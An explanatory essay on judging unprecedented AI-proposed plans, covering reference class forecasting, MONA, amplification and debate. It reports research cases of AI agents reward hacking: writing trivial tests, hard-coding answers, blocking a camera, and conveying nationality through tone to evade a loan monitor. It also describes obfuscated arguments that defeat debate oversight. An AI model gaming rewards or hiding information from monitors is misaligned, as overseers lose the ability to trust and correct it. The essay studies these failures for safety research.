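# Judging AI plans that have no precedent

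## How reviewers use past cases, and what is missing when there are none

In a review, someone other than the proposer decides whether a plan goes ahead. Funding agencies score grant applications, city councils vote on bridges, and company boards accept or refuse a new factory. The person or body that must approve, refuse or score a plan is its overseer, and an overseer who gives an opinion or a score is a reviewer. Most reviewers compare the plan with cases they know and ask how those turned out.

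AI systems now write plans in science, engineering and strategy, and some are unlike anything people have tried. A plan is unprecedented when there are no past cases that informed people would accept as relevant to it. The overseer still has to approve it, refuse it or ask for more information. Researchers disagree about how to make that decision, and their disagreement is easier to follow once we know how reviewers use past cases when they have them.

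### Review by comparison

To judge a plan by past cases, a reviewer first chooses a reference class, a set of cases similar enough to the plan that their results can help predict its own. The reviewer then finds the base rate, which is how often an outcome such as a cost overrun or outright failure occurred in that class, and adjusts it for whatever sets this plan apart. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, promotes a formal version called reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) gives the steps: choose a class of similar past projects, build the distribution of their outcomes, and find the new project's most likely place in it. Reviewers don't have to foresee which strike or design fault will delay the work, but they do need credible data on enough projects to support a statistical conclusion.

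The standard illustration is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's story about a mistake of his own. *Beware the 'inside view'* describes a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked all the members to write down, privately, how much longer a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years and clustered around two. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He ranked their team slightly below average. Fox already knew all this when he gave an optimistic estimate along with everyone else a few minutes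 earlier.

The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later. By then the Ministry of Education had lost interest, and nobody ever used the book.

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later named the two ways of forecasting the inside view and the outside view. The team had taken the inside view, looking at its own circumstances and extrapolating from the chapters it had written, which happened to be the easier ones. The outside view starts from a class of similar projects. Nobody on the team could have listed the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic tangles to come. Each was improbable, but something of the sort was likely to happen. Kahneman warns that the close match between eight years and Fox's range was a fluke and is not evidence for the method. He argues more generally that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies and can expose an inside forecast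 that is far off.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* describes an adjustment that moves the forecaster's best guess towards the class average and widens the range of uncertainty to match the class. Suppose, for illustration, that the team's guess of two years deserves a fifth of the weight and the midpoint of Fox's range, 8.5 years, deserves the rest. The forecast is then 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8.5 = 7.2 years if the team finishes the book, with a 40 percent chance that it never does. The 8.5 years comes from past cases, and only a record of earlier guesses and their results can show how much weight a guess deserves. A reviewer without a class therefore lacks both a starting point and a measured way to discount the proposer's optimism.

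### The reference class problem

Fox's answer depended on which past cases he used for comparison, a choice he probably did not notice making. He thought of teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch. He might have thought of textbooks by university psychologists, or of everything the ministry had commissioned in that decade, and those classes could well have had different base rates. Any plan belongs to many classes, and the data don't show which one is correct. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

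Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of probability, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This advice often fails to single out one class. Suppose 60 percent of tunnels go over budget, 20 percent of a certain contractor's projects do, and the contractor is now planning its first tunnel. The new tunnel belongs to both classes, and there are good figures for each but none for their overlap. Philosophers who follow Reichenbach widely hold that no inference is possible here, but Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* argues that one can often still draw a reasonable and informative conclusion. Narrowing the class also reduces the evidence. Each added detail makes the class more like the plan but leaves fewer cases in it, until the only member is the plan itself, which has no result yet.

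Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the reference class problem affects rival accounts of probability as well as the one that defines probability as a frequency. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a forecaster who makes many predictions at once can use statistical tools to reduce the problem across the batch, but these tools cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer can accept that limit because it covers many cases, but a council judging a single plan still faces the problem.

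### New to whom?

Supporters of reference class forecasting also recommend it for work that isn't routine. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that in 2005 the American Planning Association recommended it for stadiums, museums and other local one-off projects. A museum may be a one-off for its town but still have hundreds of precedents elsewhere.

Much of what people call unprecedented is new only to them and a few others. For *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate from one to ten how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Twenty-seven percent answered seven or higher. The researchers checked those 59 projects against 6,219 others and found that, in every case, the same organisation or industry had already done something similar. One manager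 gave a ten to the installation of a standard warehouse package in the Czech Republic, explaining that nobody had used the software in that country before. The company had already installed it in nearly 1,000 other locations. Each extra point of perceived uniqueness was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. This correlation comes from IT, a field with many precedents, so it doesn't show that nothing is ever new, but it is a good reason to search hard before calling a plan unprecedented.

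Some plans are new to the whole field. In 2004 a Swedish official needed to know how much to collect from the nuclear industry for dismantling its power plants, and no country had carried out such a programme. The official approached Flyvbjerg, who had no data and thought he could not help. The official proposed to take Flyvbjerg's figures for roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a floor, assume that the real cost risks were higher, and adjust the payments as experience came in. Flyvbjerg and colleagues count this as a success for the outside view, and it was a sensible solution. But it relied on the official's assumption that dismantling a reactor is at least as risky as digging a tunnel, which the transport figures did not show. An early error was also tolerable because Sweden could correct the payments later.

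The same article describes a conference where the inventors' side presented mobile texting as truly unique, until others in the room pointed to the telegraph, the telephone and the fax machine. Those earlier technologies might well have suggested that texting would spread slowly at first and then faster. But almost anything has a precedent when the comparison is that general, and base rates become less useful as the cases become less alike.

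A plan can also be new in a way that no human has yet understood. The usual example is Move 37 in the second game of a March 2016 match in Seoul, in which AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in its history. Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Hassabis (2026), who leads DeepMind, calls it decisive in *From games to biology and beyond* because, about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo, as saying that the program had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a player would choose that move.

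Move 37 is less exceptional than its reputation suggests. In an online discussion, *What was so great about Move 37*, the main developer of KataGo, a more recent Go program, wrote that today's stronger programs rate the move as good but not uniquely best, and that their evaluation of the position hardly changes from before the move to after it. This is better evidence of the move's strength than Hassabis's retelling, but it doesn't make the experts' first reaction any less surprising. The developer added that the choice rests on an intuition about which positions are good to have fifty or a hundred moves later, and that probably nobody can explain this intuition usefully. Confidence in the move comes from the strength of the programs that rate it as good, which people can measure by counting wins.

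Counting wins works because the rules of Go specify the goal perfectly. A move that raises the chance of winning is good, however odd it looks. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with tasks where the measure of success may be faulty. On such tasks, when a baffling plan scores highly, the AI may have found something good that people never discovered, or the plan may be bad and score well only because it leads to unfamiliar conditions where the measure is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues think that humans cannot in general be relied on to tell which has happened, and they propose training AI systems on an overseer's forecasts of usefulness instead of on observed results.

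### Two kinds of error, and what they cost

An overseer can err by approving a bad plan (false approval) or refusing a good one (false rejection). How sure the overseer should be before approving depends on how bad each error is relative to the other. Let *p* be the probability that the plan is good, *G* the net gain if it is good, and *L* the loss if it is bad, both measured against refusal. Approval does better on average when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

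Take a research grant of $1 million that would bring a net gain of $20 million if the idea worked. The threshold is 1/21, a little under 5 percent. The funder cannot lose more than the money, so it can watch most of its grants fail and still come out ahead, and each failure adds a case to the record. For such a funder, false rejection is the expensive mistake. It is also the one that stays hidden, since usually nobody runs the refused project to find out. Reviewers who applied a novelty penalty, a lower score for a proposal because it is new, with its quality held equal, would make that mistake more often. (The cap holds only where the research itself is harmless. A grant to modify a dangerous virus has no such limit.)

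Now suppose the loss from the bad outcome would be a hundred times the gain from the good one. The threshold rises to 100/101, about 99 percent. If a failure would kill people or destroy something that no later decision can restore, the loss has no upper limit, and any particular figure for *L* is hard to defend. An overseer can seldom justify 99 percent confidence in an unprecedented plan, because there is no reference class to help estimate *p*.

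### What a reviewer can check without precedents

Some plans need no past cases, because the reviewer can check them directly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy, borrowed from the AI researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks, such as writing a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. A fuzzy task can still be easy. Nearly everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, though few people could specify exactly what makes it one.

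The problem is hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong and not just uncertain. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without supporting evidence, that light waves travelled through this medium, until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced physicists to abandon the idea. A larger review panel would not have helped, because averaging scores reduces random error but not an error that all the reviewers share.

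How new an idea is doesn't determine whether it can be checked. DeepMind's coding system AlphaEvolve found what Hassabis describes as a novel way to multiply matrices. A mathematician can confirm that such a method gives the right product by working through the algebra, without needing a precedent.

Time can also make a fuzzy task easier to score. Griffin (2026) points out in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that a good company culture document is hard to assess on its own, but its later effect on profit might be measurable. His examples of feedback range from a virtual trading wallet, to a real one, to the value of a whole company, with increasing financial and legal risk. Even at the risky end, an irresponsible company might get several rounds of feedback. But a plan gets no second round if its failure makes another attempt impossible, and Griffin calls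 such tasks "unsafe to verify".

### An invented case: the flood defence

In an invented example, an AI system proposes to protect a coastal city from floods with rows of adjustable structures on the sea bed, which would divert a storm surge before it reached the harbour. No engineer has built such a mechanism. The only evidence for it comes from simulations, in which the city stays dry. If the council approves the plan, it will cancel its planned sea wall, and several hundred thousand people will depend on the structures in the first great storm.

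The council could compare the plan with several reference classes, such as large marine works, first-of-a-kind structures, designs that rested on simulation, and AI proposals that engineers later tested. Each might have a different base rate. Marine works could provide minimum estimates of cost and delay, much as tunnels and railways did in Sweden, but neither they nor any other past cases show whether the mechanism will divert a surge.

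Parts of it are still crisp. Engineers can check whether the code solves its equations correctly and whether the steel will bear a given load. It is a fuzzy question whether the simulated storms resemble future storms, and it becomes hard to supervise if the people who build such models share a blind spot. The AI may have scored well because it found a better defence than any engineer has, or because it found a flaw in the simulator.

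Wrongly approving the plan could flood part of the city, and no later vote would undo the damage. Refusing it is also risky, because if the sea wall is the weaker defence, it may one day fail to hold back a storm that the structures would have stopped.

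## Approve only plans whose value the overseer can foresee

The council in the flood example has a plan with an excellent score, but it can't tell whether the score comes from a better defence or a faulty simulator. On one view, the council can decide without knowing which, by approving the plan only if people it trusts can work out, before anyone builds anything, why the structures would protect the city. If they can't, the council should reject the plan regardless of its score.

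This rule can allow plans that have no precedent, because foresight doesn't require one. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research organisation working on AI for reasoning, gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers and astronomers expected the telescope to work because its deployment plan and modules were well understood. Programmers trust a new algorithm in much the same way, by reasoning about what each line does.

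The rule excludes plans that score well for reasons nobody can follow. People usually fix a faulty score by noticing the bad plans it rewards and correcting it, but that fails when nobody can tell which plans are bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare the plans that people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Much research on oversight tries to widen that area. They instead propose training the AI so that it has no incentive to leave the area, which would work even if the overseer could never recognise a bad plan outside it.

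### Where the idea comes from

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. His Arbital article *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, who works for a human, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent would instead choose the action that best served its objective, whether or not Hugh could see why.

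Christiano acknowledges that the less able of Arthur and Hugh limits the quality of Arthur's decisions, because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano suggests giving Hugh more time, computers and assistants, or having him rate Arthur's small internal choices, such as which lines of play to explore. Christiano also expects mistakes to be milder than with an agent that has the wrong goal. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur becomes a half-hearted worker, whereas an agent with the wrong goal has a motive to hide the problem.

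Hugh's ratings also have to reflect the stakes. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing under him, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur drives across. If Hugh would instead give −1,000 to crossing when the bridge will collapse, the expected rating falls to about −9, and Arthur doesn't cross.

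Ought later made a broader case for process-based supervision, which means judging a system by whether it takes the right steps rather than by its results. A business adviser that learns from company returns will favour decisions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser instead imitates decisions that look good to a supervisor in advance, after a thorough evaluation with AI tools. Ought argues that a capable system will eventually game any measure of results. It adds that, even with an honest system, results are expensive or impossible to collect for policies that take decades to play out.

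### How MONA works

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) turns these ideas into a training method. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in January 2025 as a way to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score in training but that the designers would not want if they understood it. It can be a single bad action, but in the multi-step kind the agent follows a bad strategy that requires at least two steps, such as covering a sensor and then doing what the sensor would have caught.

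In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in steps and receives a numerical reward for each. Let *r*ₜ be the reward at step *t*. Ordinary training pushes the agent towards the action with the highest expected value of

*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

up to the end of the task. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a lower value makes later rewards count for less. An action that earns nothing now can still be the best choice if it sets up large rewards later. This is how reinforcement learning finds long-range strategies, including some that no human would have thought of.

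Myopic training keeps only the first term:

*r*ₜ

This is the same as setting γ to 0. The agent no longer gains anything by preparing for later steps, which removes the incentive for multi-step hacks but also for most useful planning. MONA restores the planning by adding a second kind of reward:

*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ

Here *A*ₜ is the non-myopic approval, the overseer's forecast of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to take steps whose benefits come much later, but only where the overseer expects those benefits.

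Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program (the numbers here are invented). Thorough tests earn 0.9, and the code passes 60 percent of them, which earns another 0.6. Trivial tests also earn 0.9, because they are correct, and the code passes all of them, which earns another 1.0. With γ at 1, the totals are 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so ordinary training favours the trivial tests. Under MONA, the later pass rate doesn't count towards the reward for the tests, so both kinds earn 0.9 and training favours neither. If the overseer can see that thorough tests are more useful and adds 0.1 for them, training favours the thorough tests.

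The overseer has to make this forecast without looking at what the step led to. If the overseer let the whole task run and then reported the discounted sum of the later rewards as approval, *A*ₜ would equal γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …. The MONA objective would then be the same as the ordinary one and would reward the same hacks.

In Theorem 3.1, Farquhar and colleagues identify what the agent has an incentive to control. They draw a diagram with arrows from each quantity to whatever it influences. The agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts in choosing the action. In ordinary training, the action affects the current state, which affects the next state and so on, and every later reward counts, so the agent has an incentive to control all these states and rewards. Under MONA, only the current reward and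 the current approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control only those two and the current state. This means it still has an incentive to influence the approver. The theorem also covers only what training encourages, and an agent may behave badly without encouragement.

MONA doesn't necessarily limit the agent to its overseer's level of performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval correctly forecasts how well an expert would do from the next state onwards, a perfectly optimised MONA agent earns at least as much reward on average as the expert, because at every step it can copy the expert's choice or find a better one.

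### Three tests

The researchers tested MONA in three settings they had designed to make hacking likely and easy to see. In the main comparisons, both methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the coding test, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a small programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the test cases depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent was cheating. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Ordinary training produced the higher measured score, but MONA did better on separate,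 high-quality tests that neither agent had written. The model could already code well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this affected its learning in subtle ways.

In the loan test, the agent summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA scored roughly that. Ordinary training came close to a perfect score and hardly ever triggered the monitor, because the agent had learned to convey nationality through its tone. One applicant, a Welsh teacher, earned $61,468 a year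 and spent $61,113. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary described the same finances more negatively. Such changes sharply reduced the ordinary agent's score but did not affect MONA's.

The researchers suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training began, so the monitor may not have taught the agent to hide it. In one run, they accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still hid it.

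The loan test also shows how easily approval can come to depend on results again. In one variant, a frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the score for that decision served as the approval. The agent still learned from one step at a time, but it soon found a tone that led the frozen model to use nationality in its decisions.

The camera test takes place on a small grid, where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole, earning a point for each. The designers' own scoring, which the agent never sees, subtracts a point for the second box instead of adding one. Ignoring a small penalty for each step, the hack has a measured score of 2 and a true score of 0, while the intended behaviour scores 1 on both. Heath (2026), in *Extending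 MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the rates from the original team's released data. Ordinary training ended with hacking in 91.5 percent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 percent, while MONA ended with no hacking and the intended behaviour in 99.9 percent.

These results support the theory in settings where a multi-step hack exists. They are weak evidence about long plans because the two language-model tests had only two steps each. A further test, in which agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training never settled on the collusion the researchers had expected. In the camera test, the approval that produced the 99.9 percent result came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly, which nobody has for an unprecedented plan.

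Heath tested a more realistic approver by replacing the perfect forecasts with simple classifiers trained on examples to tell intended behaviour from hacking. The best of these runs had no hacking, but the agent did what the designers intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Both results are weak evidence, partly because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. Heath also trained his agents for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original, mostly with a single run for each configuration. Longer training might bring back the ability, the hacking or both.

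### What foresight does not stop

MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the coding test, Farquhar and colleagues sometimes saw the agent write one long if-else statement that returned the expected answer to each test case. A penalty for long code happened to make this a poor strategy. In general, they advise keeping each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and a bad one can't do unacceptable harm. They argue that hacks confined to such steps will more often be useless than dangerous.

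That advice is hard to follow in a review. A council receives a complete engineering plan, which amounts to one enormous step, and an AI that has learned to win approval has an incentive to make the plan look good when it is reviewed. An overseer can foresee the value of a strange plan only if someone explains it, but Farquhar and colleagues note that letting the agent argue for its action before the overseer scores it can make single-step hacking more likely. Explanations could therefore help bad plans win approval as well as good ones.

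Small steps can also be dangerous. Each step toward a harmful result might happen to look best to people at the time. An agent might also have picked up goals that differ from its reward, and use a single innocent-looking step to commit its later self to them. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a reasonable worry and offer no guarantee against it.

They also advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, except to protect a safety property so important that even rare, disguised failures would be intolerable. Those systems did limited harm when they went wrong, and developers could still catch most hacks by monitoring and fix them afterwards. The case for trying MONA has since grown stronger. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes agents that game their evaluators over several steps, and others that call a search tool for show and then guess the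 answer. It attributes this behavior to rewards that depend only on the final state, which leave the steps in between unconstrained, and lists MONA among the remedies. However, it adds no evidence that MONA works on large systems.

### Good plans that nobody understands

Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method gives up plans that are excellent but incomprehensible. They think a MONA agent would find it difficult, if not impossible, to learn a move like AlphaGo's Move 37, because the foresight behind it surprised the experts. They consider this trade worthwhile when AI systems are far more capable than people.

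The loss is smaller than it first appears. A MONA agent can work at a speed and scale no person could match, and it can propose a new strategy and explain why it would work. But it can't learn to pursue a plan whose value nobody can see even after an explanation. Some good plans may be like that, especially where success depends on an intuition no one can put into words.

How much this matters depends on how much each kind of error loses. Suppose a funder receives 100 research proposals that nobody can follow. Each costs $1 million, and ten of them would bring a net gain of $20 million each. If the funder approves them all, it gains $200 million from those ten and loses $90 million on the rest, a net gain of $110 million. Under the foresight rule it refuses them all and gains nothing. But if just one of the failures also did $1 billion of damage, approving everything would leave the funder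 $890 million worse off. The rule therefore suits decisions where a failure could do very large damage, but it is a poor rule for a programme of cheap, harmless experiments.

### Whose foresight?

A critic can object that forecasts reflect the forecaster's prejudices. If reviewers distrust whatever is new, that distrust would determine which plans they approve, and MONA would train the AI to propose only what they already like.

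Defenders reply that approval can rest on thousands of hours of research, a forecasting tournament or a prediction market, in which traders bet on what will happen. During training, the overseer can spend far longer on a step than would be practical in live use. All of this is compatible with MONA as long as nobody checks what the step led to.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval roughly by safety. The safest and most restrictive is to approve a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. They expect it will often be better to let the overseer judge whether a step is useful to an agent that will carry on from there, since evaluating a plan is usually easier than producing one. The next option is to hand the forecast to a more powerful predictor, but they warn about using prediction markets for this. In the loan test, traders might notice the nationality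 hidden in a summary and correctly bet on a high score, and the overseer would then unknowingly reward the hack. A market can correct for one reviewer's prejudice, but if the question is how well a plan will score, traders profit from any fault in the scoring. A research team that has to give its reasons is a better safeguard, because the overseer can ask why the plan should work.

Long study helps correct for haste and the quirks of individual reviewers, but it helps less with a mistake that the whole field shares, as physicists once shared a belief in the aether. It also takes a lot of work. An overseer who hasn't followed a project closely may be unable to tell which of a thousand sensible-looking next steps would advance it, and learning enough to tell could require redoing much of the project.

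### The rule applied to the flood defence

Under this rule, the council would set aside its most impressive evidence, the simulations in which the city stays dry, because simulated outcomes are still results. Farquhar and colleagues rank approval based on simulating the AI's own plan fifth of six, just above ordinary reinforcement learning.

The council would instead ask oceanographers and engineers to predict, without seeing the simulated outcomes, what the structures would do to a surge and why. The AI could help by pointing to something they already understand, such as the way long waves slow down and turn where the sea bed rises. If the experts could then calculate for themselves that the effect was large enough, the plan would pass this part of the review even without a precedent. They would have to do the same for the plan's other essential parts, including how the structures adjust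 during a storm and what happens if some of them jam. Their approval should reflect the stakes, as Hugh's ratings did at the bridge. A panel that thought the structures were probably better than the wall, but saw a real chance of a flooded city, should reject the plan.

The council should also ask how the developer trained the AI. If the training rewarded dry streets in the simulator, the AI had an incentive to look for flaws in the simulator, and an explanation written afterwards doesn't change that. If the training rewarded each step according to engineers' forecasts, the AI had much less incentive to look for such flaws, though it still had an incentive to please the engineers.

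If the experts can't explain how the structures would divert the surge, the council builds the sea wall and accepts that it may have refused the stronger defence.

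## Break an unfamiliar plan into claims people can judge

The foresight rule is demanding because it requires the council to understand the whole plan. Under another group of proposals, people only have to judge the separate claims on which the plan rests and check that those claims are enough to support it. AI systems split the plan into claims, and in some versions they also argue over them.

### New as a whole, familiar in its parts

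Almost every new plan has familiar parts. Nobody has built the flood defence, but engineers have long records for steel under water, hinges, electric motors, foundations in sand and control software. Those records provide base rates for each part, even though there are none for the whole plan.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, work through a similar case, a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. Learning from results would mean waiting ten years for each data point, so they instead ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. They divide the cost into construction, maintenance and so on. To estimate construction costs, they propose finding comparable projects, estimating what those cost and working out how this one differs. This gives the construction estimate a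 reference class, which the plan as a whole lacked.

Splitting a plan into claims can also let people judge things they cannot judge directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out that nobody can assess a move by AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, without being roughly as strong as the program. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play the best reply, the first can answer that, and so on until the game ends. Even a novice can then count the score. This kind of procedure could approve a move like Move 37, which the foresight rule has to reject. An argument about a flood defence has no final score, though, so it has to end in claims that people can judge.

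### Amplification, reward modelling and debate

Amplification begins with a person and an AI model that can't yet do anything useful. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the model and combines the answers. The model then trains to produce the combined answer directly. That makes it a slightly better assistant, so the person can take on slightly harder questions in the next round. If all goes well, the final model answers roughly as a huge team of copies of the person would.

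Christiano and colleagues tested this kind of splitting on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route through a small network. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. However, a hand-written program did the splitting, and the researchers say the experiments don't show whether people can split real problems.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues apply the same idea to scoring work in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), and call it recursive reward modelling. People train an assistant on a narrow task that they can score themselves, use it to help them score a more capable system on a broader task, and repeat. For example, a person training an AI to write fantasy novels would need far too long to read and score every draft. Instead, assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, and the person uses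 their reports to score the book.

The split has to cover everything that matters about the plan, because training can push any unassessed aspect in an arbitrary direction. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a split while another looks for omissions. They leave open whether small mistakes by the early assistants grow into large ones later.

Debate uses opponents instead of assistants. Two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. In Irving and colleagues' example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never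 sees a full comparison of the two places, but because each side has chosen its strongest line of argument, the exchange is also evidence about the arguments they didn't make.

All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Where the claim holds, a weak judge can settle very large questions. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a trillion and must also give the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too. Bob picks that half, and they repeat the process on it. After about 40 halvings a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

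More generally, they prove that with perfect play, a judge who can check only short arguments can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a proposed answer with no opponent to criticise it can settle only problems in NP, whose answers are quick to verify. The proof assumes that Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power.

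### A debate about the flood defence

In the council's case, Alice might claim that the structures will keep the harbour dry in a four-metre surge. (The details here are invented.) She splits this into claims about the force of the water, the strength of the steel, the range of likely storms and the time the structures need to move into position. Bob disputes the last claim, saying the joints will stick after a winter of drifting sand. Alice replies that the motors turned the joints easily in a test with sand. Bob says the test sand was coarser than the harbour's.

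An engineer who knows nothing about storm surges can settle that by measuring two samples. If Bob is right, Alice loses, even if her other claims were good. If he is wrong, the council has learned that the best objection a capable opponent could find was false. How much this is worth depends on whether Bob would have found a real flaw if one existed.

### When nobody can find the flaw

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. These debates ran into the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater could often build a case with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was wrong.

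One simple illustration uses a very large number. A quick test can show that the number has factors other than 1 and itself without finding them. The dishonest debater says it has none, and splits this into the claims that there is no factor below some value X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without finding a factor, which may be far beyond either debater's ability. The dishonest debater can then split each range again, and each new claim is a little more likely to be true.

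Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a careful judge, because the honest side might be able to show that its proof is much simpler. The physics cases were harder to tell apart. To build one, they suggest picking a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely if it is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends each part the same way. After enough rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

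Honest arguments can look the same. They are also often long, and one wrong step may ruin them. In some honest physics arguments, the judge had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step to side with the honest debater. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, someone picking steps at random has to check 950 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search, or robust enough that it fails only when many steps are wrong. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. Experts often know things through long experience, like the sense of a good position that KataGo's developer described. Breaking that knowledge into steps a layperson can check may produce an enormous argument.

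Amplification has the same weakness, since splitting a question can produce smaller ones that the model can't answer. The problem can arise even if no one is lying. If the flood defence scored well because of a flaw in the simulator, the AI may not know where the flaw is either, and could defend the plan with a thousand claims that are nearly all true.

### Writing the whole argument out

One alternative to splitting is the protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). Alice writes out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. Bob looks for a wrong step, and the human judges only the step in dispute. The paper's motivating example is a long contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. Human raters would see a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract.

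They prove that the honest side can win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. But the argument has to be short enough to write down. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the version people can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the version another AI can judge is quite short. That brings back the obfuscation problem, along with the need to split the argument and explore only part of it.

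### Putting numbers on the doubt

Prover-estimator debate, first published in June 2025, still splits a claim into parts but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits her claim and Bob estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part. Alice earns a reward when Bob's estimates at one level are inconsistent with those at the next, but only if she named the direction of the error correctly. At the bottom level, a human verdict replaces Bob's estimates.

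Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, and neither she nor Bob knows which one is false. Bob gives each part a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice will most likely pick a true part, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. She then earns almost nothing, so she no longer has a reason to hide the flaw.

But Bob could defeat a sound argument the same way, by casting a little doubt on each of many parts. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable split, in which small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole. Formally, a split is ρ-stable if, whenever each part's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. An argument with no stable split loses even if it is correct, so a lack of stability leads to false rejections, not false approvals.

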